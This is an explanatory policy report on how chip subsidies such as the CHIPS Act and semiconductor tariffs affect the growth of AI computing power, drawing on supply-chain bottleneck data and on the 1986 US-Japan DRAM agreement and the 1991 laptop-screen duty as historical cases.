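# Do chip subsidies and semiconductor tariffs speed up or slow down the growth of AI computing power?

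## How AI computing power is supplied and how subsidies and tariffs act on it

AI computing power, often shortened to compute, is the total processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. Most of it comes from accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. A handful of companies make these chips and their main parts, and most of the factories are in East Asia. Governments that want more of these factories at home have two main tools: subsidies for building chip plants, which the United States offers under the CHIPS Act of 2022, and tariffs on imported chips, which it has charged on some advanced AI chips since January 2026.

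Governments adopt chip subsidies and tariffs mainly for security and employment. As a side effect, these policies could increase or reduce the supply of compute. A subsidized plant in Arizona might add to the world's supply of chips, or it might only replace chips that Taiwan would have made. A tariff might raise what a data center's owner pays, or it might reduce the chip seller's profit instead. The outcome depends on who makes what and which input is in short supply.

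### From a chip design to a running data center

Large US companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design most accelerators, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Google, Amazon and Microsoft also develop chips for their own data centers. Nvidia's chips made up over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes estimates of AI hardware and spending.

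The designer sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the foundry for nearly all leading accelerators. In its factories, known as fabs, machines print the circuits layer by layer onto silicon discs, or wafers, which TSMC then cuts into dies. Accelerators need leading-edge chips, which are made with the newest manufacturing processes. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic fabrication at 92 percent, but that figure dates from 2021, before TSMC opened a fab in Arizona. All leading-edge fabs depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest features.

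In an accelerator, the memory sits next to the logic die, which does the arithmetic. Ordinary computers use DRAM as working memory. Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked in layers so that data can move in and out much faster. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all HBM. Epoch AI found that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of the component cost of AI chips between early 2024 and late 2025, while logic dies stayed at 13 or 14 percent.

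Advanced packaging then joins logic and memory in one unit, on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC does about 90 percent of this work as well, mostly with a method it calls CoWoS. The finished accelerators go onto circuit boards, which go into servers and racks along with ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of that assembly, largely in Taiwan and Mexico and increasingly in the United States.

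The data center is the last stage in supplying AI computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States held about 75 percent of the computing performance in a dataset of more than 500 systems, and China held 15 percent. Power matters as much as floor space. A current accelerator draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and a whole facility draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so a gigawatt can run roughly half a million accelerators. A site of that size takes about two years to build.

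### How fast the supply grows

Because each generation of chips is much faster than the last, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chip counts into H100-equivalents. It divides the number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second by the number for Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. One of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s. The ratios are based on specifications on paper, and most of the sales estimates are uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

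On this measure, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to the November 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed a little more since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find that slowdown statistically significant, and it may only reflect a lull before sales include Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

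Those figures describe new chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that the stock of all chips in the world tripled in 2025. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year. If a chip takes one quarter to get from sale to operation, perhaps 16 million of them were running. More recently, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that computing capacity grew 2.6 times over a year.

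Spending has risen more slowly than computing power because chips have improved. Since 2023, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year. If computing power grows 2.5 times a year, spending on chips must be growing about 1.7 times a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49). That is not far from what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta report. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), their combined capital investment was over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year before, and they expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. These figures include buildings and some things unrelated to AI.

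AI progress also comes from better algorithms. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* estimates that new training techniques and better data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year.

Growth this fast changes how to read the cost of a policy. Suppose a tariff permanently lowers the amount of compute that companies add each year by a share *s*, while the growth factor *g* stays the same. The supply then reaches every later level with a delay of

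delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − *s*)) / ln(*g*)

With *g* at 2.5, a one-time loss of 10 percent amounts to a delay of about six weeks. A policy that lowered *g* from 2.5 to 2.3 would cause a loss of only 8 percent in its first year, but after five years the yearly additions would be a third smaller than without the policy. One-time losses and slower growth therefore need to be analyzed separately, even when the same tariff causes both.

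### What is in short supply in late 2026

The main bottleneck in AI chip production has shifted several times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that it was packaging from late 2024 to early 2025, when the four largest US chip designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output. TSMC then expanded its packaging capacity, and memory became the main bottleneck during 2025. For data-center builders as a whole, though, electricity was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025.

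By May 2026 chips had become the main constraint on AI computing power, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It identified logic wafers and memory as the inputs in shortest supply. TSMC's 3-nanometer fabs, which make the newest accelerators, were running at or above their planned capacity, partly because TSMC was putting off maintenance. Customers had booked its 2-nanometer capacity through 2028. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked for more capacity and got none.

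Reports from later in the year also describe shortages, including in packaging. In September, Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, cited supply-chain sources on shortages in both of TSMC's newest processes and in packaging. TSMC has reportedly considered raising its packaging price by 20 percent, and packaging equipment now takes eight months to arrive, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. In November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a report from the news site The Information that an intense memory shortage had led Nvidia to ask TSMC to make memory too. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported that Broadcom had also cited shortages of optical components and printed circuit boards.

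Much of this evidence comes from trade press reports with unnamed sources, and customers who want more chips have reason to talk about shortages. Prices are stronger evidence. CNAS found that renting an H100 cost more in 2026 than several years earlier, even though old computing hardware normally gets cheaper every year and much better chips have come out since the H100's, which dates from 2023. Advanced logic and memory seem to be the scarcest inputs in late 2026, with packaging close behind. Some companies are also still short of data center space with power. In October, Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

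Production can't catch up quickly. A fab usually takes two to four years to build according to CNAS, and three to five according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). TSMC and the main memory makers also invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, because they had just lost money by overbuilding after the pandemic. Output in 2026 reflects those decisions.

### The smallest of three limits

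All of this fits into a simple rule. The computing power that the world adds in a year is the smallest of three quantities:

- (a) what buyers spend, divided by the cost of one unit of computing power;
- (b) the output of the tightest production step;
- (c) the powered data-center space available for new chips.

The smallest of these is the binding constraint, and a policy changes the total only if it changes the smallest.

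Suppose buyers have enough money for 140 units of AI computing power, memory makers can supply enough for 100, packaging plants can handle 130, and there is powered space for 120. The world adds 100 units because memory is the limit. If a tariff raises the cost of a unit by 12 percent, buyers can afford only 125 units, but the world still adds 100. A subsidy that raises packaging capacity from 130 to 150 doesn't change the total either. A subsidized memory plant that raises memory output from 100 to 115 adds 15 units. Raising memory output to 130 would add only 20, because powered space would then be the limit.

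"Cost" in (a) means the lowest price at which suppliers would still be willing to deliver, not the market price. In a shortage, the market price rises until buyers can afford only as many chips as exist, so using it would always make (a) and (b) look equal. Where the market price is far above the suppliers' minimum, as the evidence for 2026 suggests, money is not the binding constraint.

(b) is not always fixed, either. AI chips share logic fabs with chips for phones, PCs and network equipment. Epoch AI estimated that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025 but only about 12 percent of advanced logic. Because their share of logic was so small, they could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, so more spending did lead to more AI chips and fewer phone chips. They now have less capacity to bid away from other buyers. CNAS reports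 that AI demand is reaching the limit of TSMC's entire capacity on certain production lines.

The limits also affect each other over time. If a company expects to be short of electricity, it orders fewer chips, and a foundry with fewer orders builds fewer fabs. So a policy that doesn't change this year's tightest limit may still change the one that holds back computing power in 2029.

The rule works differently for a single country because chips can cross borders. When world production is the limit, a US policy that leaves the world total at 100 units can still change how many of them end up in US data centers.

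### Grants, tax credits and percentage tariffs

A grant is money that a government pays toward the cost of a plant, usually in installments as construction advances. Officials choose the recipients and can attach conditions. A tax credit lets a company subtract a percentage of its investment from its tax bill. Any company that meets the legal requirements can claim one, so the cost to the government rises with the amount companies invest. The CHIPS Act uses both. In another invented example, a 25 percent credit and a $2 billion grant would reduce the owner's cost for a $20 billion plant to $13 billion.

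Both tools lower the cost of building a fab but not the wages, electricity and materials costs of running it, so a plant in an expensive country can remain expensive to run even after a generous subsidy. They act on (b), and only once the fab is built, which takes years. The subsidized plant also has to add capacity at the production step where there is a shortage, because more capacity for older-generation chips doesn't relieve a shortage of 3-nanometer wafers.

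A percentage tariff is a tax on the declared value of an import, which the importer pays at the border. It can take effect within days and acts first on (a) by raising the cost of each unit. Supporters of chip tariffs usually hope for a slower effect, in which companies build plants in the country imposing the tariff to avoid the tax. If they do, the tariff also acts on (b), much like a subsidy that the buyers of imported chips pay for.

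### Added and relocated capacity

The number of new fabs that a government credits to its subsidies is a poor measure of their effect on the world's supply of chips. For example, a program might support plants with a combined output of 100 units. Without the program, companies would have built 60 of those units in the same country anyway, built 25 in another country, and not built the other 15 at all. The 15 units are added capacity, meaning output that would not exist anywhere without the policy. The 25 are relocated capacity. The money spent on the remaining 60 goes to the plants' owners without changing how much is built or where.

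Domestic output rose by 40 units, so the country gained more than the world did. Both figures are correct, and people who argue about chip subsidies often use different ones. The cost per unit depends heavily on which units are counted. If the program cost $10 billion, it cost $100 million per unit supported, $250 million per unit the country gained and about $670 million per unit the world gained.

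Nobody can observe what companies would have done without subsidies, so any split between investment the subsidies caused and investment that would have happened anyway is an estimate. Plans that a company announced before the subsidy existed are useful evidence, and so is its behavior where it received none. The estimate is harder to make when a subsidy may only have made a fab open sooner. A fab that opens in 2027 instead of 2030 adds capacity for only three years, although that is a long time in a market that doubles every nine months.

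Other plants may also shrink in response. If ASML is already selling every extreme-ultraviolet machine it can build, the machines for a subsidized fab may come out of another customer's order, in which case the subsidy moves capacity instead of adding it. A memory maker that sees a subsidized rival expanding may cancel its own expansion for fear of a glut. And if the 15 added units belong to a production step that already has spare capacity, they do not increase the amount of AI computing power.

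### What a tariff adds to the cost of computing

The effect of a tariff on cost is the product of three numbers:

rise in cost = tariff rate × taxed share of cost × pass-through

The taxed share is the share of total cost subject to the tariff. A tariff on accelerators alone, for example, leaves an AI data center's buildings, transformers, cooling and cables untaxed. Pass-through is the share of the tariff that is added to the buyer's price, and the seller absorbs the rest. A 25 percent tariff on goods that make up 60 percent of the cost, with 80 percent pass-through, raises the total cost by 0.25 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 12 percent. A buyer limited by a fixed budget can then afford about 11 percent less computing power.

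Governments set the tariff rate, and accountants can work out the taxed share. Pass-through is much harder to know. In a market with many competing sellers, textbook economics gives it as

pass-through = *e*ₛ / (*e*ₛ + *e*ᵈ)

where *e*ₛ is the percentage by which supply grows when the price rises by 1 percent, and *e*ᵈ is the percentage by which demand shrinks. When factories can easily make more or less, *e*ₛ is large and buyers pay nearly the whole tariff. When output is fixed, *e*ₛ is zero and sellers pay it all.

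A numerical example shows the second result, that a fixed supply and high margins together can put more of a tariff on the seller. A seller has 100 chips that cost $10,000 each to make, and the highest price at which all 100 will sell is $40,000. Under a 25 percent tariff, buyers will still pay only $40,000 a chip, so the seller has to lower the pre-tax price to $32,000 to sell them all. The seller accepts this because it still makes $22,000 a chip and has no better use for chips that already exist. Had each chip cost $38,000 to make, the seller would have cut production, and fewer chips would have reached the market at a higher price. The same reasoning applies to a dominant company such as Nvidia, as long as it wants to sell every chip it can get made.

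There are two reasons to doubt that sellers would bear the whole tariff on AI chips. One is that they can sell to other countries. Suppose that the world makes 100 chips, which sell for $1 each, and that US buyers have $75 to spend on them and everyone else has $25, roughly matching the US share of AI supercomputers. With a 25 percent US tariff, only $60 of the US buyers' $75 reaches the sellers, who now take in $85 for their 100 chips. The price before the tariff falls to 85 cents, and US buyers pay about $1.06 including the tariff, so about a quarter of the tariff has passed through to them. The world still has 100 chips, but US buyers get 71 instead of 75, and other countries get 29 instead of 25.

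The other reason is that chip companies don't always charge as much as they could. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand was about three times what the company could produce, and according to CNAS it keeps capacity for long-standing customers such as Apple even when others would pay more. When buyers are waiting in line and would pay more than the current price, a seller can add the whole tariff to the price and still sell out. Long-term contracts can have the same result if they make the buyer responsible for new taxes. Pass-through could then be close to 100 percent during a severe shortage, the opposite of what the textbook formula gives. We can't tell which case applies from rising H100 rents, because they show only that demand exceeds supply.

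Whether sellers or buyers bear a tariff does not change the number of chips made this year, because the fabs are already full. It matters more over several years. If sellers bear the tariff, they earn a lower return on the next fab and may build less. If buyers bear it, they have less to spend on computing power, which limits how much they can buy once production has caught up and spending is the limit again.

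## The US–Japan chip agreement of 1986 and the display duties of 1991

Economists have had time to study the results of two earlier US restrictions on trade in computer parts. In 1986 the United States pressed Japan into raising the export prices of its memory chips, and in 1991 it put a 63 percent duty on one type of Japanese laptop screen. Both times the government wanted to help the US companies that made the part, but US computer makers, who had to buy it, objected that they were paying for the help.

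### The dumping complaints

Japanese companies' share of world DRAM sales rose from less than 30 percent in 1978 to 75 percent in 1986, while the US share fell from 70 to 20 percent, according to *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996). Irwin is a trade economist who worked in 1986–87 for the White House's Council of Economic Advisers, where many doubted the US chipmakers' case.

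In 1985 computer sales dipped and the DRAM market shrank by about 60 percent. The price of a 256-kilobit chip fell from $31 in early 1984 to $3 by mid-1985. Mostek went bankrupt, and Intel, AMD, Motorola and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAM. Texas Instruments and Micron were the only US companies still selling it to others, although IBM and AT&T made some for their own use.

Under US law, a foreign company is dumping if it sells in the United States below "fair value", which is usually its price at home. If the home price is below cost, officials instead use their own estimate of the company's costs plus a profit of at least 8 percent. Micron filed a dumping complaint about 64-kilobit DRAM in June 1985. Intel, AMD and National Semiconductor followed with one about EPROMs, erasable memory chips that keep their data without power, and in December the Commerce Department opened its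 own case on newer DRAM. The department calculated average dumping margins (the gap between fair value and the actual price) of 21 percent for the 64-kilobit chips and 40 percent for the newer ones. Margins for EPROMs went up to 188 percent.

These figures are weak evidence that Japanese companies were selling at a loss to destroy their rivals. The one company that gave the Commerce Department verifiable profit data had earned a profit of more than 8 percent on its 64-kilobit chips in the first half of 1985. Japanese companies also had losses and layoffs in the slump, and a US government working group attributed three quarters of the fall in US chipmakers' revenue to weak demand. Preliminary dumping margins can be especially far off. In a later case against South Korea, the department first used Micron's information to put Samsung's margin at 87 percent, then cut it to 0.74 percent after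 getting cost data from the Korean companies.

Low prices also have an innocent explanation in this industry. Irwin and another economist, Peter Klenow, found that the cost of making a DRAM chip fell by 20 percent every time total past output doubled (Bown and Wang 2024, *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy*). After three doublings, a chip costs about half as much to make (0.8³ = 0.51). A company that sells its first chips below their current cost can therefore sell more, learn faster and still make money over the life of the product. Economists call this forward pricing. According to *Flawed Policy*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Brookings Institution economist Kenneth Flamm argued in his book *Mismanaged Trade* that US officials had mistaken forward pricing for dumping.

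### Minimum prices, a market-share target and the 1987 tariffs

Japan settled at the end of July 1986, just before the duties on newer DRAM and EPROMs would have become final. The Commerce Department then set a minimum US price for each Japanese company every quarter, based on that company's costs. Japan also agreed to monitor its companies' prices in other countries. US chipmakers had insisted on this monitoring because a minimum price in the United States alone would have driven Japanese chips into other markets where US companies sold.

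The US chipmakers also wanted more sales in Japan. Their trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, had filed a complaint under Section 301, the US law on unfair foreign trade practices. It said the US chipmakers held 55 percent of the European market but only 11 percent of the Japanese one. In a secret letter, Japan accepted that the US industry was realistic in expecting foreign companies to hold slightly more than 20 percent of the Japanese market within five years.

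Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) tried to raise chip prices by cutting the supply. It gave companies production targets, delayed export licenses and in February 1987 recommended a 10 percent cut in output. Chips were still cheaper in Asia. Irwin retells stories of traders who flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them over the US border by car. A trunk could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price difference of $2 per chip made the trip worth $50,000.

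In April 1987 President Reagan put tariffs of 100 percent on $300 million worth of Japanese laptops, desktop computers, televisions and power tools, but not on chips. The administration attributed $135 million of this to continued dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market share. Japanese companies then followed MITI's instructions more closely, and by November the administration had removed the dumping part of the tariffs.

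The foreign share of the Japanese market rose from 8.5 percent in mid-1986 to 20.2 percent at the end of 1992. US companies sold more of every type of device, which Flamm took as evidence that the market-share target worked. But such a target only shifts sales from some suppliers to others, without adding to the supply of chips.

### Prices, profits and who paid

The US price of a 256-kilobit DRAM almost doubled within weeks of the agreement because the Commerce Department had based the first minimum prices on old cost data. The department lowered the minimums the next quarter. The US price later rose over a longer period, from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988, while long-term contract prices in Japan hardly changed.

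That understates the cost to buyers, because memory normally gets cheaper. The Semiconductor Industry Association put the usual decline at 25 percent a year. At that rate the chip would have cost about $1.24 by the end of 1988, so buyers were paying nearly three times the trend price. Flamm estimated that the agreement added more than $100 to the price of a $600 personal computer, according to Reason's *When the Chips Are Down*. A computer with one megabyte of memory, a generous amount for a cheap machine at the time, needed 32 of these chips. An extra $2.26 per chip adds $72, and a retailer's markup could bring that near $100. So Flamm's figure is plausible as the whole gap between the actual price and the trend, but the agreement did not cause all of that gap, because computer sales were also growing fast again in 1988.

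EPROMs help separate the two causes. They also had minimum prices, but their price did not jump. US companies had never left the EPROM market, and the Japanese share was much smaller, so Japanese companies had little power to raise prices by selling less. Most DRAM buyers had no alternative to Japanese suppliers. DRAM prices stayed well above the official minimum even after MITI became less active in 1989, and Irwin cites evidence that Japanese companies had learned from the production controls how to restrict output together.

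Most of the extra money went to Japan. Market analysts whom Flamm cited put Japanese profits on one-megabit DRAM alone at $1.2 billion in 1988. Irwin also reports a rough calculation by the economists Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott of the agreement's effects:

| Group | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| US buyers of chips | −$1.2 billion |
| Foreign chipmakers | +$835 million |
| US chipmakers | +$260 million |

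By these numbers, the United States lost $940 million, and buyers paid about $520,000 for each of the 2,300 chip jobs that the agreement created or saved. Another equally rough estimate is that computer makers lost one job for every DRAM job that survived.

Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, noted that the agreement also put electronics companies outside Japan at a disadvantage. The minimum price did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese companies could buy memory for less. US computer makers had warned in 1986 that expensive chips might force them to move production overseas, but they did not organize against the agreement until 1989, when IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a lobby group. In 1991 the governments renewed the agreement without the minimum prices.

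### The case for the agreement

The Semiconductor Industry Association defended the agreement in 1988 in Tech Monitor, a trade publication that opposed the agreement. It said that US memory makers had lost $2 billion in 1985–86 and that the likely alternative was duties of up to 188 percent, which would have raised prices in the United States above those elsewhere and driven computer manufacturing abroad. The association also denied that the agreement had caused the DRAM shortage of 1988. It said that the factories in use that year had been built in 1985 and 1986, when companies were losing money, and that ending the agreement would not have produced any more chips.

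That was probably true of 1988 itself, since nobody can build a chip factory in a few months. But the agreement had already been in force for two years. Irwin found that MITI's production cuts had affected decisions about new capacity, and Flamm traced the price differences between regions to reduced investment in Japan. The slump and the agreement both held back investment, and the available estimates do not separate their effects.

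The US companies still making DRAM did well after the agreement. Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988, and DRAM brought in as much as 60 percent of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988. But none of the companies that had left the market came back. Several of them joined with computer makers to plan a shared DRAM company, U.S. Memories, which collapsed in January 1990 because Apple, Sun and other large buyers would not commit to buying its chips. The best argument for the agreement is that it may have saved Micron, which is now one of the three main suppliers of HBM to AI companies. The agreement certainly helped Micron, but Micron had already survived the price collapse of 1985, and the recovery in computer sales would have raised its income anyway.

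The agreement did more for South Korean companies. It did not cover them, so they could sell at the higher price without limiting their output. Irwin found that this sped up the entry of Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. Bown and Wang report that South Korea's share of US chip imports grew from 6 percent in 1987 to 16 percent in 1999. Subsidized credit from the Korean government also contributed. The memory businesses of Goldstar and Hyundai later became SK Hynix, so all three of today's main HBM suppliers earned more from DRAM in the late 1980s because of the agreement.

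The agreement held back capacity in Japan, led South Korean companies to add some capacity sooner, and moved a little to the United States, where Japanese companies opened production lines to avoid the minimum prices. By 1992 Micron was filing dumping complaints against South Korean companies. The agreement therefore seems to have delayed the fall in memory prices by a few years rather than permanently changed how fast they fell.

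### Taxing the screen but not the laptop

The association's warning about duties came true three years later, with a different part. In 1990 a group of small US companies complained that Japan was dumping flat-panel displays. In August 1991 the United States put a duty of 62.67 percent on active-matrix liquid crystal displays, the kind Apple used in its Macintosh Portable. The duty applied to screens imported on their own but not to the same screens imported inside laptops.

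Suppose that a laptop sells for $3,000 and contains a $900 screen. A factory in Singapore has $2,100 left for the other parts, wages and profit. A US factory has to pay $564 in duty on the screen, which leaves $1,536, or 27 percent less. It cannot raise its price, because the laptop from Singapore still sells for $3,000. In general, the duties change the amount left for everything except the taxed part by

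change = (*T* − *a* × *t*) / (1 − *a*)

where *t* is the duty on the part, *T* is the duty on the finished product, and *a* is the part's share of the finished product's price before duty. When *T* is zero, the result is always negative. A manufacturer will move assembly abroad if this loss is larger than the cost of moving and any extra cost of working there.

Computer makers responded within months. Japanese companies that had been assembling laptops in the United States moved the work back to Japan, as the economist Susan Skeath reported in the *New England Economic Review* in 1993. Apple considered Singapore and Ireland, and Compaq and IBM threatened to leave as well. Those threats may have been partly lobbying, since the two companies were suing to overturn the duty at the time. Firmer evidence comes from Hosiden, a Japanese screen maker that sold 60 percent of its active-matrix exports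 to the United States. It stopped those shipments after Apple and other customers arranged to build their laptops in Europe and Asia, where Hosiden continued to supply them, according to Tech Monitor.

As a remedy, Tech Monitor suggested charging the duty on imported laptops too, but only on the screen's share of their value. In the formula, this sets *T* equal to *a* × *t*, so the change is zero and assemblers have no reason to move. Laptop buyers would still have paid more. The government did not adopt the idea.

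US screen makers gained little from the duty. They were far too small to supply Apple or IBM, and the computer factories that might have become their customers were leaving the country. In November 1992 OIS Optical Imaging Systems, the only US company still making active-matrix screens, asked the Commerce Department to remove the duty. Newspapers linked the request to OIS's new business ties with Apple. The duty ended in June 1993.

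The government then turned to subsidies. The Defense Department gave OIS $48 million toward a plant in Michigan, and OIS matched it. The plant was meant to produce 160,000 screens a year. In all, the department spent about $600 million on flat-panel displays from 1991 to 1995, mostly on research. US companies still had a very small share of the world market in 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Flat Panel Displays in Perspective* (1995).

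### What applies to AI servers

The incentive to move assembly abroad is stronger for AI servers than it was for laptops because chips make up more of a server's value. If accelerators were 70 percent of a server's price, a 25 percent duty on accelerators alone would leave a US assembler with 58 percent less to spend on everything else than a foreign competitor selling at the same price. Contract manufacturers could quickly shift the work to their existing factories in Taiwan and Mexico. Extending the duty to whole imported servers would instead leave the US assembler with 25 percent more to spend, which is one argument for current proposals to tax servers as well as chips.

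But servers are also parts of a larger product, the computing that cloud customers buy. A cloud company can sell computing from a data center in Canada to a customer in Texas over a cable without paying customs duty. A tariff on servers therefore gives cloud companies a reason to build abroad, just as the screen duty did for laptop makers. They would respond more slowly, because a data center takes much longer to set up than a laptop assembly line.

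The 1986 agreement is a less exact guide to the effects of a tariff. Japanese chipmakers kept the extra money from its minimum prices, whereas tariff revenue goes to the US Treasury. The agreement also began in a glut, when US chipmakers were using less than half of their capacity. MITI's production cuts withheld chips that companies could have made, which a tariff would not do while leading-edge fabs are full.

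New suppliers are also much less likely to appear now. DRAM chips from different companies were interchangeable, and in 1988 a production line cost up to $200 million, so Korean companies could enter the market while prices were high. Bown and Wang note that a new fab now costs around $20 billion, and a chip designer can't move a design made for TSMC's process to another foundry without reworking it. If a tariff made TSMC's chips more expensive, US buyers would face high prices as DRAM buyers did in 1988, but without a new supplier like Samsung about to enter the market.

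Memory is still a fairly standard product, but far fewer companies make it now. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron sell nearly all DRAM, and consumers have accused them in a class action of restricting supply to raise prices, according to Asia Times. If the United States negotiated minimum prices or export limits with South Korea today, it would be asking two of those three companies to sell less.

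## The CHIPS Act: how much chip capacity the subsidies added

US plants had 37 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity in 1990 but about 10 percent in 2022. The CHIPS Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, set aside $39 billion for companies that build or expand chip plants in the United States, far more than the $48 million the Defense Department gave OIS for a screen factory about thirty years earlier. The Act also created a tax credit with no upper limit. Its effect on AI computing power depends on whether companies would have built the same capacity somewhere else, and whether the new plants make the parts that AI companies are short of.

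### Where the money went

By January 2025 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $30.7 billion to 19 companies for 40 projects, plus $5.5 billion in loans to two of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026), a July 2026 report by the office that does research for Congress. About 59 percent of the award money was for leading-edge logic chips and 20 percent for leading-edge memory. That makes roughly $24 billion for the two inputs that are scarcest in late 2026. Seven companies got most of the money:

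| Company | Awards and loans (up to) | Main products of the subsidized plants |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC | $11.6 billion | Leading-edge logic |
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Leading-edge logic |
| Micron | $6.4 billion | Memory |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Leading-edge logic |
| Texas Instruments | $1.6 billion | Older-generation chips |
| GlobalFoundries | $1.6 billion | Older-generation chips |
| SK Hynix | $1.0 billion | Memory for AI chips |

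The department pays this money in stages, reimbursing part of each company's spending as the company reaches agreed milestones. The companies expect to finish their projects between November 2024 and October 2033, so some of the 40 will not make chips for years. Amkor, which packages chips for other companies, won $407 million for a plant in Arizona but has delayed the start of production from 2027 to 2028.

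The tax credit is probably the larger subsidy. Any company that builds a plant for chips or chipmaking equipment can claim it, with or without an award. In July 2025 Congress raised the credit from 25 to 35 percent of the investment, starting at the end of that year. Samsung's award covers 12.8 percent of the $37 billion it planned to spend on two sites in Texas. If all of that spending qualified for the 35 percent rate, the credit would be worth $13 billion, nearly three times the award.

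The same is likely true for the country as a whole. Companies have announced more than $825 billion of US chip investment since the act passed, according to the South Korean news site iNews24 (박, 2026, *관세로 압박하고 세액공제 연장 추진…美 반도체 투자 유치 총력*). If only a third of that investment qualified at 35 percent, the credit would cost about $96 billion, three times as much as all the awards.

Only projects that begin construction by the end of 2026 qualify for the credit. On November 19, 2026, Senators John Cornyn of Texas and Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill to extend the deadline by five years. It went to the Senate Finance Committee, whose leaders from both parties had said in August that they would pursue an extension. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, wants the credit to last until 2032. As 박 reports, Gelsinger argued that a long guarantee attracts more plants than a high rate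 for a short time, because choosing a site, getting permits and building take years. Those long lead times also mean that a lapse would have little effect on chip output before about 2029, since plants already under construction would keep the credit.

Michel (2026), in *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, urges Congress to let the credit expire and calls it a data-center subsidy. The credit subsidizes data centers only if it makes chips cheaper or relieves a shortage. When it pays for a plant that a company would have built anyway, the chipmaker keeps the money. Much of the extra money from the increase to 35 percent probably went to such plants, because the increase came too late to affect decisions to build plants already under construction.

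### What companies would have built anyway

A subsidy can more easily change where a company builds a fab than whether it builds one. Suppose a fab would cost $20 billion to build in Taiwan and $24 billion in the United States, and the company expects it to earn $23 billion after running costs. Without a subsidy, the company builds in Taiwan. A US subsidy of $5 billion lowers the US cost to $19 billion, so the company builds there instead, and world capacity doesn't change. If the company expected to earn only $19.5 billion, it would build nowhere without the subsidy, and the same $5 billion would add a fab to world capacity. Subsidies therefore add the most capacity when companies expect poor returns.

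Chip companies expected poor returns in 2023, after the glut that followed the pandemic. But the Commerce Department did not announce its first preliminary grant agreement until December 2023, or its first final award until September 2024. Most of the large awards became final in November and December 2024, when AI companies were already buying nearly all of TSMC's packaging output. The tax credit covered projects that started in January 2023 or later, so it is more likely than the grants to have kept some projects going through the slump.

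Several companies waited for the grants. GlobalFoundries committed to a second fab in Malta, New York, in July 2021 but, according to local media, held back its construction plans until the act passed. In January 2024 TSMC delayed its second Arizona fab by at least a year, citing uncertainty about its award as one reason. These delays show that the money affected the timing, but not that the companies would have given up the plants without it, because a company that expects a subsidy has a reason to wait for it even if it would build anyway. Some plants might have opened sooner if Congress had never discussed subsidies.

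Plans announced before the act are also imperfect evidence of what companies would have built without subsidies, because the companies may already have expected them. Samsung announced its plant in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021, nine months before the act became law, but the Senate had already passed an earlier version of the bill, and senators had first proposed about $52 billion for chips in June 2020. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020. According to American Compass, a conservative think tank that favors industrial policy, TSMC did so at the urging of the first Trump administration and expected support.

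American Compass defended the act on its second anniversary, in 2024, by pointing to how TSMC's plans had grown. The company first promised to invest $12 billion in Arizona, then $40 billion after the act passed, and $65 billion once the government had confirmed its subsidies. Samsung's plans in Texas grew similarly. This is good evidence that subsidies attracted investment to the United States, but neither company said the larger plans were in addition to what it would have built in Taiwan or South Korea.

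Later increases in promised investment are harder to credit to the grants. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that an award of 4 percent or less of a project's cost seemed more appropriate than what the Biden administration had agreed to. Only 2 of the 40 projects had awards of 5 percent or less. TSMC and Micron brought their awards below 4 percent by promising to invest more. Micron got another $275 million and TSMC got nothing extra, so something else must have persuaded them. AI demand, the tax credit and the threat of tariffs are all plausible reasons.

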